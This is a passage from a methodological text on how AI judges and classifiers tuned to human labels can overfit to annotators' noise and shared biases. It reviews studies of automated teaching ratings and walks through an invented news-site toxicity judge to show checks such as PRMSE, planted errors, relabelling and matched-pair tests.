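Noise weakens the correlation between two measures of the same thing, even if they would agree perfectly without it. The standard correction, called disattenuation, divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Dividing a model's correlation by its agreement ceiling, as in the earlier speech-quality example, corrects only for noise in the labels. Disattenuation also corrects for noise in the model's scores.

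Hardy compared a rater's score for one lesson with an encoder's score for a different lesson by the same teacher. This prevents the quirks of a single lesson from inflating the correlation. With generalisability $G$ in place of reliability, the corrected correlation is

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{G_{\text{raters}} \times G_{\text{encoders}}}}$$

For imprecise language, the denominator is √(0.09 × 0.15), or 0.116. An observed correlation of 0.06 would become 0.52, and one of 0.12 would become 1.03. The correction increases sampling error by the same factor. With 1,500 independent pairs of scores, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.026, or 0.22 after correction.

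After the correction, the encoders and raters were clearly correlated on most items. Of the four items Hardy examined in detail, the encoders did best on imprecise language, where they did at least as well as people on nearly every test. They also passed the correlation test on remediation of errors, despite their slightly lower generalisability. The result for students' questions and reasoning was unclear. For teacher explanations, the correction cannot be calculated because its denominator is zero, so Hardy treats the original correlation of 0.46 as possibly spurious.

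Hardy also reports that the raters' corrected correlation with each other was 1.0 on every item, and infers that infinitely many experts would converge on the same score. This is weak evidence because the correction nearly guarantees a value of 1.0. The correlation between two raters who watched different lessons by one teacher roughly equals the generalisability, and the correction divides that correlation by the generalisability. Even if the experts did converge, they could still be wrong, because the correction doesn't remove a bias they share.

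### A cue that counted against Black teachers

The raters agreed least on the item about developing mathematical generalisations from examples. Their scores correlated with each other at only 0.19, while the encoders' scores correlated with a rater's at 0.33. Hardy found that all the encoders had learned a spurious cue in the language of these lessons and were biased against Black teachers. Fewer than 1% of the training labels for this item had the top score, so the encoders could have learned what top-scoring teaching sounds like from a small number of lessons. Hardy describes this as overfitting to a sample that may have been biased.

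This is the most direct example of harmful overfitting in the study, but the explanation seems incomplete. A cue that reflected only chance features of a few training lessons would not help on new ones, yet the encoders still agreed with raters more than raters agreed with each other. The encoders may also have learned something valid, or the test labels may contain the same bias. The encoders' generalisability on this item was also higher than the raters' (0.08 against 0.03), so a team could not have detected the problem from either statistic.

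To find the bias, Hardy used a statistical model that estimates a "true" score for each lesson from all the ratings, then estimates how far each rater or encoder departs from that score for Black and for White teachers. This can reveal raters who are harsher than the rest, but a prejudice everyone shares could become part of the estimated true score.

### What happened to alignment with learning during training

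*Measuring Teaching with LLMs* comes closest to directly testing whether tuning to these labels goes too far. Hardy trained encoders for five epochs (passes through the training data) and compared their scores with both the expert ratings and value-added throughout training. The best models reached correlations above 0.65 with the experts on CLASS and exceeded the average rater on MQI.

Models that agreed more with the experts generally had a stronger overall relationship with value-added, with correlations between roughly 0.2 and 0.4. This did not hold for individual items, and for some, alignment with learning could fall as agreement rose. Hardy warns that continued training may overfit models to noisy annotations of individual items, and that perfect agreement with experts may be the wrong goal for a tool meant to predict student outcomes.

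The two results can both be true because Hardy measured the overall relationship with canonical correlation, which finds the weighted combination of item scores that best matches a weighted combination of value-added measures. Weights can be negative, so an item can contribute to the correlation even if higher scores on it go with less learning. The overall correlation therefore shows that the scores contain information about learning, but not that a higher score means better teaching. With 25 items to combine, some correlation would appear even if the scores were noise, although this matters less when comparing models on the same 25 items.

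Memorised noise is unlikely to be the main reason for the falls on individual items. If the encoders were mostly learning raters' random mistakes, their agreement with experts on new lessons should have stalled or dropped, but it generally kept improving. Habits that the raters share are a more likely cause, because learning them also raises agreement on new lessons.

There is also an innocent explanation, which Hardy partly suggests. Early in training, an encoder may give similar scores on every item, based on a general impression of the lesson that could track learning fairly well. With more training, it learns to distinguish good explanations from good use of student ideas, and each score becomes more specific. If a particular skill has little effect on test results, a better measure of that skill will correlate less with learning than the general impression did, even though the encoder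 has improved at the task the raters were given.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a better measure of each skill, such as ratings from many more experts with different habits. Value-added cannot measure each skill because it is a single result for everything a teacher does.

### Sixteen prompted models

In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) asked 16 LLMs to rate excerpts from the same project's transcripts on seven items, four from MQI and three from CLASS. They used a basic prompt, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with more detail from the rubric.

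The models agreed with each other more than they agreed with the experts. Each model's scores on different items were also more correlated than the experts' were, as if they all reflected a single overall impression of the lesson. Hardy and Kim suggest that the models learned a similar rough representation of what good teaching looks like in text, perhaps because their training data was similar.

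Hardy and Kim used Kendall's τ to compare these ratings with learning. Ignoring ties, τ is the share of lesson pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. A τ of 0.10 therefore means that the measures put 55% of pairs in the same order and 45% in the opposite order.

Even the experts' ratings correlated only weakly with value-added. In a preliminary check, τ was 0.12 for precise language, 0.07 for behaviour management, and 0.02 for both instructional dialogue and remediation of errors. For comparison, ranking teachers by years of experience gave values between about 0 and 0.04.

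Many of the LLMs' ratings were negatively related to learning. Models that agreed more with the experts were no better aligned with value-added, and often worse. Some smaller or older models aligned slightly better with learning but agreed less with the experts. Hardy and Kim think these models often relied on superficial features that happened to go with higher gains instead of following the rubric. Models built for longer reasoning were not measurably better on either comparison.

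Hardy and Kim repeated the analysis after adjusting the value-added scores for factors such as district, class make-up and the teacher's mathematical knowledge. The average alignment across models was then negative on all seven items, from −0.12 for students' questions and reasoning to −0.36 for behaviour management. Some of these adjustments are debatable. A teacher's mathematical knowledge may be one reason the class learns more, in which case adjusting for it removes part of what a good rating should detect.

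### Why combining models made things worse

Combining several models usually helps if their errors are independent. Hardy and Kim tried giving more weight to models that scored well on a test of teaching knowledge and, separately, keeping only lessons that all the models in a group rated the same.

Weighted groups of models and groups that voted unanimously were both often worse aligned with learning than individual models. On remediation of errors, the median τ fell from about −0.15 for individual models to −0.28 for the weighted groups. On behaviour management, τ fell below −0.2 for groups that voted unanimously.

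Averaging should have this effect when the models share a bias, because it removes only the errors that differ between them. If the shared part is negatively related to learning, removing the noise makes the relationship more negative. The unanimous groups are harder to interpret, because they cover only lessons on which the models agreed, and those lessons may be unusual.

The evidence that the experts' own ratings track learning is also weakest for remediation. Their ratings passed five of Hardy and Kim's seven robustness checks on this item and all seven on the other three. A large negative figure on remediation may therefore be due as much to the item as to the models.

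Hardy and Kim also asked how much of the error a developer could fix by changing the model or prompt. They took the squared difference between each rating and the value-added score, and divided its variation among the model, the prompt, the item, the lesson and their combinations. They conclude that the choice of model and prompt reliably explains only 15% of that variation.

The choice of model alone explained 7% and the prompt 2%, but combinations that also involved the particular lesson explained much more. When Hardy and Kim considered whether ratings were too high or too low, all the factors involving the model or prompt together accounted for as much as 56%. Changing the model would therefore change many ratings, but there is little reason to expect it to improve them on the next set of lessons. The 15% is also imprecise because, with only three prompts, the 95% interval for the prompt's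 share ran from 0 to 58%.

The abstract of *Knowledge without Wisdom* attributes much of the misalignment to the models' common training, but the paper's breakdown of the variation supports this only weakly. Error that all the models share on a given item and lesson accounted for 4% of the variation, or 12% when the direction of the error was included. Hardy and Kim acknowledge that this shared error also includes measurement error in the comparison with value-added.

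### How much the comparison with learning can prove

It may seem odd that models can move closer to the experts and further from learning when the experts' ratings are positively related to learning. With relationships this weak, it is entirely possible. Let $a$ be the correlation between the labels and the outside criterion, and $b$ the correlation between a model and the labels. The model's correlation with the criterion can be anywhere between

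$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} \quad \text{and} \quad ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

Hardy and Kim cite earlier research in which CLASS ratings correlated with value-added at 0.18. A model that correlates with those ratings at 0.65, as the best encoders do, could have any correlation with value-added from −0.63 to 0.86. Only a correlation with the ratings above 0.98 would guarantee a positive one. Agreement is stronger evidence when the labels correlate more strongly with what they were meant to measure. In the earlier invented example, the average of three annotators correlated with toxicity at 0.77, so a model's correlation with that average would only need to exceed about 0.64 to guarantee a positive correlation with toxicity.

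Some of the weakness comes from the value-added scores. A teacher's score can change a lot from year to year, and Hardy and Kim compare its accuracy to that of predicting a baseball pitcher's earned run average from the previous season's. Researchers disagree about how well the scores isolate the teacher's contribution, because schools do not assign students to teachers at random and statistical controls cannot capture every difference between classes. Tests also miss some effects of good teaching, such as students' interest in mathematics.

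Noise in value-added would pull the models' correlations towards zero, so it cannot explain why so many were negative. Bias in value-added could explain it, if the models give higher ratings to a style of teaching that is more common in classes whose value-added scores are too low. Chance could also contribute. An earlier set of ChatGPT ratings on this test set covered 223 teachers, which would give τ a standard error of about 0.045 if each teacher counted once. A τ of −0.15 is more than three standard errors below zero, but Hardy and Kim enlarged their figures to correct for noise in value-added, so the uncorrected value is closer to zero.

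Similar results from sixteen models are also much weaker evidence than sixteen independent results would be. The models rate the lessons alike, so a chance relationship between their ratings and value-added scores in this sample would show up in all of them. The encoder studies draw on the same project, so they are not independent either. According to Hardy and Kim, only one other dataset links classroom recordings, expert ratings and value-added scores, and it is not public.

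The models also had less information than the raters, who watched video while the models read transcripts. A transcript may show little of how a teacher manages behaviour with a look or a gesture. Each excerpt covered only a few minutes of a year's teaching. Hardy and Kim included the trained encoders as a baseline to check that transcripts contain enough information for the task, and the result reassured them that transcripts do.

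The main limitation is that nobody had tuned the 16 LLMs to these labels, so their poor alignment with learning cannot result from overfitting to the raters' noise or biases. The finding is still evidence about validity, because a model's agreement with these experts was a poor guide to whether it could recognise teaching that raises test scores.

That still matters for tuning by selection. A team with 16 models and three prompts has 48 combinations and would normally pick the one that agrees most with the experts. On these data, that combination would often have predicted learning less well than one with lower agreement, and more labels from the same experts would not have helped.

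### Evidence from clinical diagnosis

An older example from clinical psychology points the other way. In Goldberg's 1970 study, mentioned earlier, psychologists interpreted patients' personality tests, and simple formulas fitted to their judgments matched the patients' diagnoses slightly better than the psychologists did. Those diagnoses did not come from the psychologists whose judgments were used to fit the formulas.

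Goldberg's formulas had very little capacity to memorise individual cases, unlike an encoder or a fine-tuned LLM. They could still copy a psychologist's consistent mistakes, such as giving too much weight to one part of the test. Fitting human judgments improved accuracy in his study because it removed the psychologists' day-to-day inconsistency, which had lowered accuracy more than the consistent mistakes did.

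## How can a team detect this overfitting in practice?

Few teams have test scores or diagnoses to check a judge against, but they can still learn a lot about what it has fitted. The cheapest checks need only the labels a team already has. The table lists the checks roughly in order of cost. Most of the cheap ones detect only random noise.

| Check | What it needs | Warning sign | What it can expose |
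|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning against held-out agreement | Nothing new | Tuning agreement is much higher | Random noise |
| Agreement against the ceiling | Several labels per item | Tuning agreement is well above the ceiling | Random noise |
| Agreement by level of dispute | Several labels per item | High agreement on disputed tuning items only | Random noise, individual readings |
| Planted errors | Another training run | The judge repeats them | Capacity to memorise |
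| Held-out annotators | Annotators' identities, another run | Lower agreement with the people left out | Individual habits |
| Same people relabel | Repeat labels, weeks later | The judge matches their old labels better than their new ones | Random noise |
| Different people relabel | New annotators | Agreement drops on one kind of item | Shared bias |
| Blind expert review | Experts | Experts reject labels the judge agrees with | Shared bias, label errors |
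| Matched pairs | Rewritten items | An irrelevant feature changes the verdict | Bias in the judge |
| Second dataset | Labels from elsewhere | The gain from tuning does not carry over | Conventions of the original labels |
| Outside criterion | A measure independent of the labels | Agreement rises while the link to the criterion weakens | Loss of validity |

We will apply all of these to an invented judge that a local news site has fine-tuned to flag toxic reader comments. Three of the site's twelve annotators labelled each of 1,000 comments, and the majority vote is the gold label. The team trained the judge on 800 comments for six passes and held out the other 200. As in the earlier example, each annotator picks the pool's majority label with probability 0.8, so the ceiling on agreement with a majority of three is 89.6%.

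### Comparing scores on existing labels

It helps to first measure how much the judge's verdicts vary between identical runs. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) had two small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same pairs of answers repeatedly. On average, about 14% of verdicts changed, although around three in ten questions produced no changes. At that rate, a judge's agreement with 200 labels would typically move by about 2 points between runs. Retraining adds variation too. In *TamilEOT* (2026), Santhoshkumar trained a model to detect whether a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn or only paused. Three training runs with identical settings gave accuracies up to 0.87 points apart, so Santhoshkumar treats any difference below about one point as noise.

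The news site's judge matches the gold label on 776 of the 800 tuning comments (97%) and 176 of the 200 held-out ones (88%). The gap of 9 points is nearly four standard errors, so the judge has almost certainly memorised some labels. Memorising them may not have made it worse, because 88% might be the best any judge could do on new comments. A small gap would not rule out overfitting either, because the gap could be small if the labels in both sets shared a bias or if the held-out set contained near-copies of the tuning comments.

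It helps to compare the judge's agreement on both the tuning and held-out comments with the ceiling. On 200 items, a ceiling of 89.6% has a standard error of 2.2 points, so agreement would have to reach about 94% to be two standard errors above it. On 800 items, it would have to reach about 92%. The judge's 97% on the tuning comments is well above both thresholds, and its 88% on the held-out comments is unremarkable.

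If held-out agreement is clearly above the ceiling, neither memorised slips nor a shared bias can explain it, so the team should look for duplicated comments or a mistake in the ceiling. With few labels per item, the usual mistake is to set the ceiling too high, which hides memorisation.

*TamilEOT* uses a different kind of limit, the agreement that a perfectly accurate model would reach. An LLM that accepts audio, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had labelled the clips, and Santhoshkumar estimated how often it was right from 197 clips that a person had also labelled. Each clip also came with two cruder signs of whether the turn had ended, the other speaker's behaviour and the breaks in a human transcript. Where these agreed, the LLM's labels were 99.3% accurate, and where they conflicted, 93.5%. Weighting the two groups by their share of the test set gives

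$$0.623 \times 99.3\% + 0.377 \times 93.5\% = 97.1\%$$

A model that scored much above 97.1% would therefore be agreeing with the labeller's errors. A model can exceed this limit on new items by learning the labeller's consistent mistakes, so comparing its accuracy with the limit can reveal a shared bias, which the agreement ceiling can't do.

The best released model reached 86.1% on the test set, well below the limit. But the larger version reached 98.99% on its training clips, against 87.18% on development clips. If 2.9% of the training labels were wrong, a model that missed only 1.01% of all labels must have reproduced about two-thirds of the wrong ones. That calculation is fragile because the error rate is based on 197 clips and one listener. The labels' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 94% to 99%, and at 99% the training score would not show that the model had reproduced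 any errors.

### Where the late gains come from

The team at the news site saved a copy of the judge after two passes through the tuning comments. The table compares that copy with the final version. The last column gives the highest expected agreement any judge could reach without memorising labels.

| Tuning comments | After two passes | After six passes | Best without memorising |
|---|---|---|---|
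| Unanimous (416) | 408 (98.1%) | 414 (99.5%) | 98.5% |
| Split two to one (384) | 304 (79.2%) | 362 (94.3%) | 80% |
| All (800) | 712 (89.0%) | 776 (97.0%) | 89.6% |

Of the 64 matches gained after the second pass, 58 were on split comments. That alone doesn't show overfitting, because 80 of the 88 mismatches left after two passes were also on split comments, so genuine improvement would have come mainly from there too. The evidence of overfitting is the 94.3% match rate on split comments, where the text should allow only about 80%. On the held-out comments, the judge matched 102 of the 104 unanimous labels but only 74 of the 96 split ones (77%).

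A model's agreement with human labels normally falls as annotators disagree more. In *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a competition to predict how annotators' labels would divide, the 14 best systems were less precise on the more disputed items. So if a model's agreement is equally high on disputed and undisputed tuning items, but lower on disputed held-out items than on undisputed ones, the model may have overfit.

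In practice nobody knows that the limit on split comments is 80%, so the held-out comments are the safer comparison. Small differences on the held-out comments may be due to chance. For a test set of 900 items, 125 of them with labels no better than coin flips, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculated that two equally good systems could differ by up to 35 correct answers by chance. Their bound is very cautious, and the usual normal approximation gives about 16.

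Nor should the team respond by throwing the disputed items away. When Santhoshkumar trained only on undisputed clips, test accuracy fell by 5.1 points.

### PRMSE, for ratings on a scale

Automated essay scoring has a measure that removes random rater error from the comparison. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, recommend the proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE, which researchers in educational testing had developed. It compares a system with the "true score", the average that infinitely many raters would give, which is the same as the expected rating in Cumlin's ceiling formula:

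$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error against the true score}}{\text{variance of the true score}}$$

A value of 1 means the system predicts the true score perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than giving every item the average score.

The true scores are unknown, but a team can estimate the formula's value from two ratings per item. Suppose pairs of ratings on a five-point scale have an average squared difference of 0.80.

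1. Half of that, 0.40, is the error variance of one rating. The average of two ratings has half as much, 0.20.
2. The averages vary across items with a variance of 0.95. Subtracting the error leaves 0.75 for the true score.
3. The judge's mean squared difference from the averages is 0.35. Subtracting the same error leaves 0.15.
4. PRMSE is 1 − 0.15/0.75 = 0.80.

Without the correction, the equivalent figure (R²) would be 1 − 0.35/0.95, or 0.63.

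Loukina and colleagues tested PRMSE on 10,000 simulated essays with known true scores. They evaluated one scoring system against pairs of raters who ranged from poor to good. Depending on the raters, R² ranged from 0.43 to 0.71, while PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the correct value of 0.80.

The correction assumes that the raters' errors are unrelated to the system's errors. Memorisation breaks this assumption, which helps a team detect overfitting. If the judge above had memorised its tuning labels and differed from them by only 0.05, step 3 would give 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15, and PRMSE would be 1.20. A value above 1 normally means that too few items have two ratings, but on a large tuning set it suggests that the judge has fitted the raters' errors.

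Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 items with two ratings each, or perhaps 500 if the two sets of ratings correlate above 0.65. The number of double-rated items matters, not their share of the dataset. With 100 such items and unreliable raters, some of their estimates were around 1.6.

PRMSE does not correct for bias that raters share, because that bias is part of the true score as defined in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023). Casabianca and colleagues also found no accepted threshold for a good value, and PRMSE can conflict with other measures. One test item had a PRMSE of only 0.25 but a quadratic weighted kappa (a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more) of 0.86.

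In their main experiment, Casabianca and colleagues degraded the automated scores for one item in an English test for schoolchildren. Two of the degraded versions had nearly the same PRMSE, 0.68 and 0.66. On a shortened test, one placed 98.7% of pupils at the same performance level as human scoring did, and the other placed 92.2%. A team should therefore check both the PRMSE and how the judge's errors affect the team's decisions.

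Researchers have begun to apply PRMSE to LLM judges. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports both PRMSE and weighted kappa for four models grading answers from Massachusetts school tests. It also cites an earlier study in which untuned models had a PRMSE of −0.62, much worse than giving every answer the average mark.

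### Planting errors

A team can test directly whether a judge memorises labelling mistakes by adding some to its tuning data. The team at the news site picks 40 tuning comments with unanimous labels, flips those labels and retrains the judge with the same settings. The judge repeats 2 of the 40 planted errors after two passes and 29 after six. The original judge, trained on the correct labels, gave the flipped answer to only 1 of these comments. So the judge learns general patterns in the first two passes and memorises individual labels almost entirely in the last four.

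Planted errors on clear comments are probably harder to learn than real slips, which tend to fall on borderline comments, so it is only mildly reassuring if the judge reproduces few of them. The flipped labels may also make the judge worse, so the team should discard it after the test. To run the same test on an automatic prompt search, the team can flip some of the labels that the search uses, then check whether the winning prompt contains a rule or an example that reproduces the flipped labels.

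The team can also plant a false pattern in the labels. If it relabels every comment that mentions parking as toxic, in both the tuning and held-out sets, the judge will probably learn the rule and keep its high held-out agreement. The team can then run its checks on this judge to find out which ones would miss a bias shared by both sets, though the test gives no information about the real labels.

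### Holding out annotators

If the team has recorded who gave each label, it can leave some annotators out of the tuning. It tunes the judge on labels from nine annotators, then checks on the held-out comments how often the judge agrees with individual labels from those nine and from the other three. The judge agrees with 79% of labels from the nine and 78% of labels from the three, so it has not learned much that is specific to the nine.

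The test can only clearly detect a gap of about 8 points or more, because the 200 held-out comments have 600 individual labels and only about 150 of those come from the three people left out. Even a clear gap might arise because those three label less carefully than the others. To check, the team can add some of their labels back to the tuning set, as Geva and colleagues did with their writers, and see whether the gap closes. If all twelve annotators share a bias, that bias will not produce a gap.

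### Asking the same people again

A team can identify slips in the old labels by having the same people label the comments again. Suppose the original annotators relabel 100 of the tuning comments a month later, without seeing their earlier answers, and the judge matches 97 of the old majority votes but only 85 of the new ones. A judge that had learned only the answers these annotators usually give would match about 90 both times, so this one has probably learned some of their slips too.

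How often people change their labels depends on the person and the item. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026), experts labeled 111 sentences twice, and each expert repeated between 71% and 90% of their labels. Most of the changes were on complicated sentences.

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, use repeat labels to separate slips from settled opinions. They define a person's primary label as the one that person would give most often if asked many times. If each label departs from the primary one with probability $p$, and there are two categories, a person's two labels for an item will differ with probability

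$$r = 2p(1-p), \quad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 2r}}{2}$$

At the news site, 54 of the 300 repeated labels changed, so $r$ is 0.18 and $p$ is 0.10. This means about one label in ten is a slip.

The next step removes the slips from the vote. If a share $s$ of labels say "toxic", the share of people whose primary label is "toxic" is

$$s^* = \frac{s - p}{1 - 2p}$$

An 80–20 split in the pool becomes 87.5–12.5, so slightly more than half of the minority labels are opinions that the annotators would usually repeat, and the rest are slips.

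Gordon and colleagues then score a classifier against each annotator's estimated primary label instead of the majority vote. They applied this to 1.8 million online comments collected by the Google unit Jigsaw, in which annotators had labelled some comments more than once. A popular classifier's ROC AUC, the probability that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, fell from 0.973 against majority votes to 0.726 against primary labels.

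Most of the fall comes from people disagreeing with each other, so it does not mean that the classifier was overfitted. An oracle that always gave the majority label scored only 0.734, although a classifier that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic could score higher.

The correction is also only partly successful. In 2,662 cases, one person had labelled the same comment at least three times, so Gordon and colleagues could estimate that person's primary label well. Their method moved the oracle's ROC AUC about a third of the way from its uncorrected value to the value based on those labels. The method also does not remove biases that annotators share, because a prejudiced annotator's primary label reflects that prejudice.

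### Asking different people

For the next check, the site recruits new annotators, including people who speak the regional dialect some readers write in. Three of the new annotators label each held-out comment.

| Held-out comments | Judge matches original labels | Judge matches new labels |
|---|---|---|
| In dialect (20) | 18 | 3 |
| Other (180) | 158 | 157 |
| All (200) | 176 (88%) | 160 (80%) |

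Nearly the whole drop comes from 20 comments. The original annotators and the judge labeled most of them toxic, but the new annotators mostly labeled them acceptable. None of the earlier checks showed any sign of this.

The result shows that the labels depend on who gives them, but it doesn't show who is right. New annotators' labels are stronger evidence when the annotators agree with each other. In *Marginal utility, matrix factorization, and the Key-Value (KV) cache* (2026), three new annotators labelled 50 documents from a set in which an audit had revised some of the original labels. They saw neither the original labels nor the revised ones. Their kappa with each other was 0.93 on the broad categories, but each matched the original labels on only 76% to 80% of documents, which supports the revision. On finer categories their kappa was only 0.64, so their labels were much weaker evidence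 about which version was right.

### Blind review by experts

Reading the cases where an LLM judge disagrees with human labels often reveals a simple cause. Fang and colleagues describe an LLM that rated the specificity of students' study goals. It disagreed with the experts on seven of ten conversations, each time scoring one point too high. Its explanations showed that it was also giving credit for goals being measurable, which the prompt had not ruled out.

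Reviewers who know which label came from the judge may favour one side, so they should label the items without seeing either label. They should also review some items on which the judge and the human labels agree. In *TamilEOT*, for example, all seven LLMs that Santhoshkumar tried as labellers disagreed with the human listener on three of the 197 clips. Santhoshkumar listened again, decided that the LLMs were right and changed the human labels, which raised every LLM's measured agreement by 1.5 points. The corrections may well be sound, though Santhoshkumar does not describe the second listen as blind. Rechecking labels only when the models disagree with them can move the labels only towards the models, and it cannot find mistakes that the models share with the listener.

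The news site gives its experts all 24 conflicts from the held-out set, mixed with 40 comments chosen at random from the 176 on which the judge and the gold label agree. On the conflicts, the experts side with the judge 17 times and with the annotators 5 times, and find both labels defensible twice. They also reject the shared label on 4 of the 40 other comments, all of which are harmless and written in dialect. If the team had reviewed only the conflicts, it would have missed these errors and concluded that the judge was better than its labels.

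If the same proportion holds for all 176, about 18 of the agreed labels are wrong. Together with the 17 conflicts where the judge was right, that makes about 35 wrong gold labels out of 200. A perfectly accurate judge would therefore agree with the gold labels only about 82% of the time. The judge's 88% is above this figure, which is the news site's equivalent of the 97.1% in *TamilEOT*. The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on four comments.

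By the same count, the judge is right on about 175 of the 200 comments, which is more often than its own gold labels are. It has averaged out the annotators' occasional mistakes, but it has also learned their prejudice.

### Evidence from outside the labels

Matched pairs can show whether the dialect itself causes the verdicts. A speaker of the dialect rewrites 60 harmless comments without changing their content, and the team runs the judge on both versions. The tuned judge flags only the dialect version in 47 pairs and only the standard version in 1. Before tuning, the same model flagged only the dialect version in 9 pairs and only the standard version in 2, so tuning made a slight existing bias much worse.

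A team that already suspects a particular feature of biasing the model should test pairs of texts that differ only in that feature before paying for new labels, because pairs cost little to make. The main risk is that rewriting a text to change the feature also changes something else. Translation software, for example, can make the text awkward. This method can also find only biases that someone has thought to test for.

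A team can also search more broadly for irrelevant features that predict the labels. Santhoshkumar trained a deliberately weak classifier on ten crude features of the sound, such as loudness and duration, that should not reveal whether a speaker has finished, so it should do little better than chance. The first set of labels came from a rule that drew its "unfinished" examples from longer stretches of speech, so the finished and unfinished clips differed by 0.46 standard deviations in how much speech they contained. With the LLM's labels, this difference fell to 0.17, yet the weak classifier's ROC AUC rose slightly, from 0.601 to 0.622, so it helps to check features one at a time as well as together. A team working with text could do the same with length, punctuation and dialect, though a feature may predict toxicity for a good reason.

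Testing on a second dataset shows how far the benefit of tuning extends. Tuning raised agreement from 78% to 88% on the site's held-out comments, but only from 76% to 79% on comments labelled by another newspaper's moderators. Much of what the judge learned seems to be specific to the site, its readers or its annotators. This is weak evidence, because the other newspaper may define toxicity differently, and its moderators may share the annotators' bias.

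The best check is to compare the tuned and untuned judges against an outside criterion, if the team can find one. Using the same items for both judges cancels some of the noise, but the team still needs a lot of data. If the two judges' scores correlate at 0.8 and both are only weakly related to the criterion, it takes about 640 items for a change of 0.05 in the correlation with the criterion to reach two standard errors. The news site considers using complaints that its editors have upheld, but the editors wrote the labelling instructions and may share the annotators' view of the dialect, so the site decides that it has no outside criterion.

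### What the news site should do

The site should rewrite its instructions, then relabel the comments in dialect. The new instructions should state that dialect is not a sign of toxicity and include examples of harmless and abusive comments written in it. About 100 of the 1,000 comments are in dialect, so collecting three new labels for each would take 300 labels, a tenth of the original effort. People who know the dialect should do the relabeling, since new instructions alone may not change the original annotators' habits.

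The team should also stop training after two passes. This takes no extra work and removes most of the memorisation, but it would not have fixed the main problem, because the judge can learn a bias in the first two passes as easily as any other pattern.

If the new annotators and the experts had agreed with the original labels, stopping the tuning earlier would have been enough. More labels from the same people would have helped if the gold labels had been mainly noisy, but here they would only measure the same bias more precisely. Changing the target to the share of annotators who choose each label would suit comments on which people have settled but different views. For the dialect comments, it would teach the judge that harmless text is 80% likely to be toxic.

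The team has looked at the 200 held-out comments too often to use them again. It needs new comments, including extra ones in dialect, and should decide in advance what would count as success, such as the judge flagging only the dialect version in at most 5 of the 60 pairs. If the repair works, the team should expect agreement with the old labels to fall by 6 points, because a judge without the bias would match them about 82% of the time.

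### What to report

A published result should give readers enough information to run the cheap checks themselves and to see which of the expensive ones the team carried out. At a minimum, it should include:

- the construct, the full instructions to annotators and the decision that the judge will inform;
- who the annotators were, how many labelled each item, whether they conferred, and how their labels became gold labels;
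- the individual labels with anonymous annotator numbers, or at least the share of items at each level of disagreement;
- how often annotators repeated their own labels, if anyone asked them to;
- the agreement ceiling, how the team estimated it, and its margin of error;
- how many prompts, models and settings the team tried, and which labels it used to choose between them;
- the exact model version and final prompt, because, as Fang and colleagues point out, companies can change hosted models without notice;
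- agreement before and after tuning, on both the tuning and the held-out items, with margins of error and the variation between identical runs;
- the same figures split by level of disagreement and by any group of writers or kind of text that annotators might treat differently;
- whether the same annotators, conversations or topics appear in both sets;
- every label that the team corrected, with the original label, the reason for the change, and whether the reviewer could see the judge's answer;
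- which checks for shared bias the team ran and what they found, or a plain statement that it ran none.
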